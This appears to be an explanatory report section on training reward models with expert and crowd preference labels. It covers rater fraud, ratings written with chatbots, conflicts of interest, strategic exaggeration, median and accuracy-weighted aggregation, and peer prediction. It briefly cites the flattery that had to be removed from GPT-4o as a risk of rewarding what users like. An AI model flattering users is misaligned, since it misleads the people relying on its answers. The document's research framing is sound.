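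Developers can also train on a language model judge's labels in specialist subjects. *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention* (Franzone, Noël and colleagues, 2026) began with 100 expert-written questions about criminal law in the Australian state of Victoria. A language model judged other models' answers, and the team turned its judgements into 1,220 preference pairs. Training with DPO on legal and general pairs raised accuracy on the team's own test by up to 25.6 percentage points. Part of that gain may reflect agreement with the judge, since the judge also labelled the test. The training also led to a 16.2-point improvement on a separate test about US housing law, which is better evidence that it was useful. Neither result shows whether lawyers' labels would have worked better.

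The MultiPref experiments don't settle the value of expert labels either. Jha didn't train a reward model, and Huang and colleagues' reliability weights didn't separate experts from crowdworkers.

Researchers could test this directly on the same dataset by training one reward model on the experts' labels, another on the crowdworkers', and others on both with different expert weights, keeping the items and the number of labels the same. Repeating the training after randomly swapping labels between the two groups would show how large a difference chance alone produces. The final test would need answers that specialists had checked against reliable sources, because testing on more expert preferences would favour the model trained on them.

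The researchers would also have to compare the groups at equal budgets. At the prices in the earlier example, one expert label costs as much as 20 crowd labels. Experts could win when each group supplies 10,000 labels but lose when each has $10,000 to spend. Experts would have the best chance in subjects where crowdworkers share a misconception.

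## Keeping weighted ratings honest

Giving a rater more weight helps only if the expert on record does the rating and reports what she thinks. It also gives people more reason to cheat, because a heavily weighted account can change more results. Suppose the expert whose weight of 2.20 let her outvote five crowdworkers rents her account to someone who, like each crowdworker, is right only 60% of the time. The group's accuracy falls from 90% to 60%, below the 68% the five crowdworkers would reach by majority vote on their own.

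### False identities and borrowed credentials

The data company Scale AI ran a programme called "Bulba Experts" that used specialists to train Google's models. Landymore, in *The AI Company Zuckerberg Just Poured $14 Billion Into*, summarises a 2025 investigation by *Inc.* magazine, which obtained internal documents about the programme. Between March 2023 and April 2024, contributors submitted large amounts of gibberish, false information and text from ChatGPT. A former manager said that clients required certain degrees but nobody checked whether contributors had them. Some people Scale caught came back by disguising their location. Scale disputes the story and says it removed spam before anything reached customers. If it did, the documents show how many impostors applied and got in, but not how much they affected Google's models.

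Checking identity documents isn't enough, because the person who passes the check may not be the one who does the rating. For AlgorithmWatch's *Scams and Shadow Workers*, reporters went undercover in online groups that trade accounts on Outlier, a rating platform that Scale owns. When one reporter posed as a Spanish resident, a man with a Kenyan phone number offered to open an account in the resident's name and route his own traffic through a home connection in Spain. Another reporter advertised an account and offered 40% of its earnings to whoever did the rating. One applicant said a Canadian account owner already gave him 50%, and that he could handle maths, chemistry and biology.

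It is unclear how common the trade in contributor accounts is, because the claims come from people selling a service, and one seller took $100 from the reporters without delivering an account. Business Insider's *AI training is booming* counted at least 100 Facebook groups that offered real or fake accounts. Outlier says it verifies every contributor and monitors their behaviour afterwards. One man complained to the reporters that Outlier had blocked 40 of his accounts.

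The applicant may know chemistry, but the account's weight would reflect someone else's record. Because a test at admission can't detect a later change of rater, the work needs enough gold questions (ones with known answers) mixed in throughout to reveal it.

Staff can also let in the wrong people. Mercor recruits professionals to produce training data for companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic. Forbes' *Mercor's 23-Year-Old Billionaire Founders Grapple With Employee Fraud And North Korean Infiltration* (2026) reports that, according to former employees, a manager recruited his father and brother as "experts" and sent them hundreds of thousands of dollars in bonuses. Mercor says it recovered the money and that customers lost nothing. Gazetteer SF's *New troubles at Mercor* cites a former employee who said that the father did most of a project requiring doctoral-level computer science. The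 former employee described him as an expert in the subject, so his work may have been good, but a customer who expected judgements from many people would have received mostly his.

Mercor employees also suspected that North Korean operatives had used stolen credentials to get work there. Kurir's *Skandal u srcu AI revolucije* describes video interviews in which several people worked together to pass as one candidate. Mercor then tightened its checks, which reduced suspicious applications but did not end them.

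Stricter checks also create a security risk, because the company must store the data it collects. Mercor confirmed a security breach in 2026, and Biometric Update's *AI company's breached biometrics, ID document images make deepfake fraud easier* reports that the stolen data appear to include identity documents, faces and voices. A thief could use these to impersonate a real expert on another platform.

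### Ratings written by language models

A genuine expert can still hand the work to a chatbot. An early study, *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence* (Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West, 2023), estimated that 33–46% of Mechanical Turk workers asked to summarise research abstracts had used a language model. The estimate was based on keystroke records and a classifier for machine-written text.

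More recent figures vary widely between platforms. *A Penny for Your Prompts* (2026) gave the same five-minute survey to about 50 people on Mechanical Turk and 50 on Prolific, a platform popular with academic researchers. Its detection rules flagged 83.7% of the Mechanical Turk respondents and 8% of those on Prolific. About 41% of the Mechanical Turk group also had closely related internet addresses, which may mean that some were working together. These results show that a developer can't assume that one platform's rate holds on another. The two studies don't establish a trend, because the samples are small and answering a survey is a different task from writing a summary.

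Neither study tested specialists, and the best evidence about them is journalistic. For *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*, Cox (2026) spoke to contractors on OpenAI projects, two of whom worked for Mercor. They said that employers had dismissed people for using AI, and one said it happened "all the time". Mercor confirmed that it bans the practice and removes anyone it catches. An internal document told reviewers not to use AI detectors, which it called unreliable, and to judge the overall pattern of someone's work instead, looking for signs such as repetitive wording and very fast completion. Most of these signs appear only in written comments, so a rater who asks a chatbot which answer is better and clicks that one leaves little to inspect except timing.

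Crowdworkers who consult the same model will share its mistakes, and when they do, Dawid-Skene gives little weight to an expert who disagrees with them.

Checks on LLM judges also become circular when the human annotators see a model's suggestions. In an experiment with 410 annotators, *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025) showed some crowdworkers a language model's suggested labels. These workers were no faster, but they felt more confident and their answers moved strongly towards the model's. When tested against the resulting labels, the same models had F1 scores as much as 0.56 higher on some labels than when tested against an unassisted crowd's, because the assisted labels were closer to the models' answers.

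Banning experts from consulting language models would also make some ratings worse. In the *Skywork-Reward-V2* project, people who worked with language models curated preference data better than people who worked alone, particularly on objective tasks where a model with tools could check the facts. One compromise is to record the expert's own verdict first, then let her consult a model and revise it. The developer can see how often she revised her verdict and look up the answers in those cases. This still relies on her not consulting a model before she gives her first verdict.

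### Experts with a stake in the result

Some experts train models to do work they used to be paid for. *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* ("Their new job is teaching AI to replace them"), a 2026 article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, describes a content marketer who lost her work to ChatGPT and then took a job at Mercor writing prompts, ideal answers and criteria for judging them. Her managers referred to the customer only as "the client". This secrecy makes it harder for raters to favour or punish a particular company, but it also means they can't declare a conflict of interest.

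A grievance doesn't always lead to bad ratings, and the marketer said she liked the work. But a contractor who had trained models for several companies told Cox that they either chose answers at random or deliberately picked the worst one. They doubted this made much difference, since hundreds of others were rating too. If 100 raters supply equal amounts of data with equal weights, one saboteur accounts for 1% of the loss, but giving that person a weight of 10 raises the share to about 9%.

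A developer can detect a rater who usually picks the worse answer much more easily than an expert who rates honestly except where her profession could gain. For example, a pharmacist might favour answers that tell the user to call a pharmacist. That is often good advice, so the developer can't tell from her ratings alone whether she is protecting patients or her profession. Comparing her ratings with those of hospital doctors and patients would help, since they have less to gain from the referral.

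Payment by the developer is more likely to bias ratings when a panel compares rival companies' models or decides whether a model is safe to launch than when it rates answers for training. In training, both answers usually come from the same company's models, so a wish to please the company doesn't favour either one. GDPval is mildly reassuring, because OpenAI recruited the graders and a Claude model came first. A developer can reduce the pressure by paying the same fee whatever the verdict, and by hiring panel members for fixed terms so that they can't lose their next assignment over an unwelcome rating.

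### Exaggerating to move an average

Even an honest expert with no financial interest may exaggerate her ratings if she thinks the other panelists are wrong. *Online Learning from Strategic Human Feedback in LLM Fine-Tuning* (Hao and Duan, 2024) gives the example of a user who rates an answer 0 or 10 to pull the overall score towards their real opinion.

Suppose a panel scores an answer from 0 to 10. The other raters average 5, and one rater believes the right score is 7. If her share of the total weight is $w$ and she reports $r$, the result is

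$$R = 5(1-w) + wr.$$

With $w = 0.2$, an honest 7 gives a result of 5.4, and a 10 raises it to 6.0. With $w = 0.5$, an honest 7 gives 6.0, and a 9 gives the 7 she wants. To get a result of 7, she needs to report $5 + 2/w$, which is within the scale whenever $w$ is at least 0.4.

Exaggeration also distorts the record of what raters think. If two raters with equal weight think an output deserves a 6 and a 7, their honest scores average 6.5. Once each responds to the other's exaggeration, the first reports 2 and the second reports 10. The average drops to 6, and a developer reading the scores sees an eight-point gap between raters who differ by one point.

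A simple choice between two answers leaves less room for this, because a rater can't vote for A more than once. The problem mainly affects numerical scores, stated probabilities and rubric points.

### What a median protects and what it loses

Taking the median, or middle score, removes most of the reward for exaggeration. Suppose the other four raters in the example give 4, 5, 5 and 6. If the fifth rater gives her honest score of 7, the median is 5 and the average is 5.4. If she reports 10 instead, the median is still 5, but the average rises to 6.0. Reporting a score below 7 can't help her either, since it could only move the median further from 7.

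The economist Hervé Moulin proved a general version of this result, which applies when each person has one preferred score and likes others less the further they are from it. The result also holds for a weighted median, the score with half the total weight on either side, as long as the weights are fixed beforehand. If the fifth rater had 48% of the weight and the others 13% each, the weighted median would be 6, and she could not raise it by exaggerating. If she had more than half the weight, the median would always be her own score, so she would have no reason to misreport it.

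The median ignores how far the other scores are from it. If four crowdworkers give a dangerous answer an 8 and a pharmacist gives it a 1, the median is 8, the same as if all five had given it an 8. The average would fall to 6.6. A developer who uses medians should therefore check separately for unusually low scores from people with relevant knowledge.

Whether the median keeps raters honest also depends on what they want. Hao and Duan (2024) assume that raters want the system to pick their own number. Everybody then tries to guess the middle, and the reports converge on an arbitrary score that perhaps nobody believes. Hao and Duan (2026), in *Truthful Online Preference Aggregation for LLM Fine-Tuning in Mobile Crowdsourcing*, add that even when raters are honest, a system that uses the median never comes to give the most accurate one full credit.

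*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) applies the median to reward models. A method is strategyproof if nobody can gain by misreporting. The paper's algorithm uses each rater's choices to estimate how much they value each feature of an answer, such as caution or brevity, and how uncertain that estimate is. It then takes the median across raters for each feature. If five raters value caution at −2, −1, 1, 2 and 3, the median is 1, and the model becomes more cautious. If the last rater exaggerated and appeared to value caution at 30, the median would still be 1.

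The protection is only approximate, because the algorithm estimates people's values from limited data and chooses pessimistically within the range of uncertainty. The paper also proves a guarantee about the trained model when raters follow their best strategies, even if those include exaggeration. That proof assumes the model can adjust each feature independently, but in real answers features affect each other. Adding a warning, for example, usually makes an answer longer. As with any median, the rater who knows most has no more influence than the others unless somebody has already given her a larger weight.

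### Updating weights when the truth arrives

Hao and Duan's own remedy is to make exaggeration cost influence later. Each rater states a probability $\hat P_{ij}$ that the first answer in pair $j$ is better. Once the truth $p_j$ arrives (1 if the first answer was better, 0 if not), the system updates rater $i$'s weight for the next round:

$$w_i^{t+1} = w_i^{t}\Big(1-\frac{\alpha}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\big(\hat P_{ij}-p_j\big)^2\Big).$$

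Here $m$ is the number of pairs in the round and $\alpha$ sets how quickly weights change. Every rater's weight shrinks, but the weights of less accurate raters shrink faster.

A rater minimizes her expected squared error by reporting her true confidence. If she is 70% sure and reports 70%, her expected error is $0.7 \times 0.3^2 + 0.3 \times 0.7^2 = 0.21$. If she reports 100%, it rises to 0.30. With five raters and 100 rounds, Hao and Duan's formula sets $\alpha$ at about 0.12, and the honest rater would end up with roughly three times the weight of the one who exaggerates.

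A proof shows that the weighted rating's average disadvantage against the best single rater shrinks towards zero as rounds accumulate, while the disadvantage of a plain average or median does not. Simulations agreed with the proof, but they used random numbers for both the raters' opinions and the "true" preferences, so they didn't test whether real people would cheat.

The proof also assumes that raters want as much total influence as possible over the whole period. Someone who cares about one issue might rate honestly for months, then lie about that issue. With $\alpha$ at 0.12, a rater who is completely wrong on every pair in a round loses at most 12% of their weight, which is a small loss for someone who wants a model to recommend a particular drug.

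The method also needs a ground truth, which the 2024 paper takes from customers' experience of the trained model. For chatbot answers, this could reward raters for predicting what users like, including the kind of flattery OpenAI had to remove from GPT-4o. The 2026 paper uses firmer evidence, such as road sensor data that later shows whether a route was congested. Hao and Duan say ordinary crowdsourcing has no equivalent to this evidence.

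If the correct verdicts never become known, the formula cannot compare ratings with them, and the weights stay at their starting values. Using the majority verdict instead would be worse. For example, a pharmacist who is 90% sure that answer B is better, but thinks there is a 90% chance that the majority will choose A, would protect her weight by reporting only a 10% chance that B is better.

### Paying for careful work

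A developer can also reward raters directly for honesty. *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) gives two reasons why this is difficult with preference ratings. Raters may legitimately prefer different answers, so there is usually no true label to reward them for matching. The quality of the finished model does reflect their work, but it is known late, is noisy and combines everyone's effort, so it is weak evidence of who was careful.

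Bonuses therefore have to depend on a smaller check. Suppose a developer can verify 20 of a rater's judgements and pays a bonus if at least 17 are right. A careful expert with 90% accuracy earns the bonus 87% of the time, and a careless one with 60% accuracy earns it 2% of the time. If careful work takes an extra $100 of the expert's time, a bonus of about $118 makes that work worthwhile.

The same scheme costs much more when experts can copy answers from a language model. An expert who copies from a model that is right 85% of the time would earn the bonus 65% of the time with almost no effort. The bonus would have to rise to about $456 for careful work to pay better than copying.

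Peer prediction, a method that pays raters according to how their answers relate to other people's, can work without verified answers. *Evaluating LLM-Contaminated Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth* (2025) adapts it to give no credit for agreement that a language model could have produced. The developer asks a model the same questions and measures how much raters' answers correlate after accounting for the model's answers. For example, two pharmacists might each choose B on ten of the 50 pairs where the model prefers A, with eight of those choices in common. Chance would produce an overlap of about two, so they have probably noticed something real. Two raters who copied the model and each changed ten answers at random to hide it would overlap on only about two.

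The method catches simple cheating, but according to the paper, catching people who adapt their strategy may require many verified answers. It also can't distinguish shared knowledge from a shared misconception, and it gives little credit to an expert who is alone in being right, such as a pharmacist who spots an error that her peers and the model all miss.

### Naming the panel

Publishing the names of panel members lets outsiders check for false credentials and undeclared interests. A journalist could find out whether a panel member listed as a cardiologist is on the medical register, or whether a drug company pays her.

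Companies and campaigners can also use published names to decide whom to lobby, and disclosing individual votes makes this worse. Secret ballots discourage bribery partly because a buyer can't confirm how someone voted. If a panel publishes every member's ratings, a drug company can check whether a member it paid gave the ratings it wanted, and a doctor who gives an unpopular rating may face pressure from colleagues or her employer. Fear of reprisal already affects ordinary raters. The content marketer who worked for Mercor asked for a pseudonym, as did most of the workers in the same article.

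A reasonable compromise is to publish members' names, qualifications and interests but keep their individual ratings private. The developer still needs those ratings to calculate weights, so an independent auditor could hold the list that connects names to ratings and check that nobody has removed experts for disagreeing. This works poorly for tiny panels, because a unanimous verdict from a three-person panel reveals how each member voted.

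The case for naming raters also depends on how much influence each one has. When five specialists' answers become the standard for a medical chatbot, their role is close to a public office, and patients have good reason to know who they are. Naming one of several thousand raters, each with a tiny share of the weight, would expose that person to harassment, and the public would learn almost nothing about the model.
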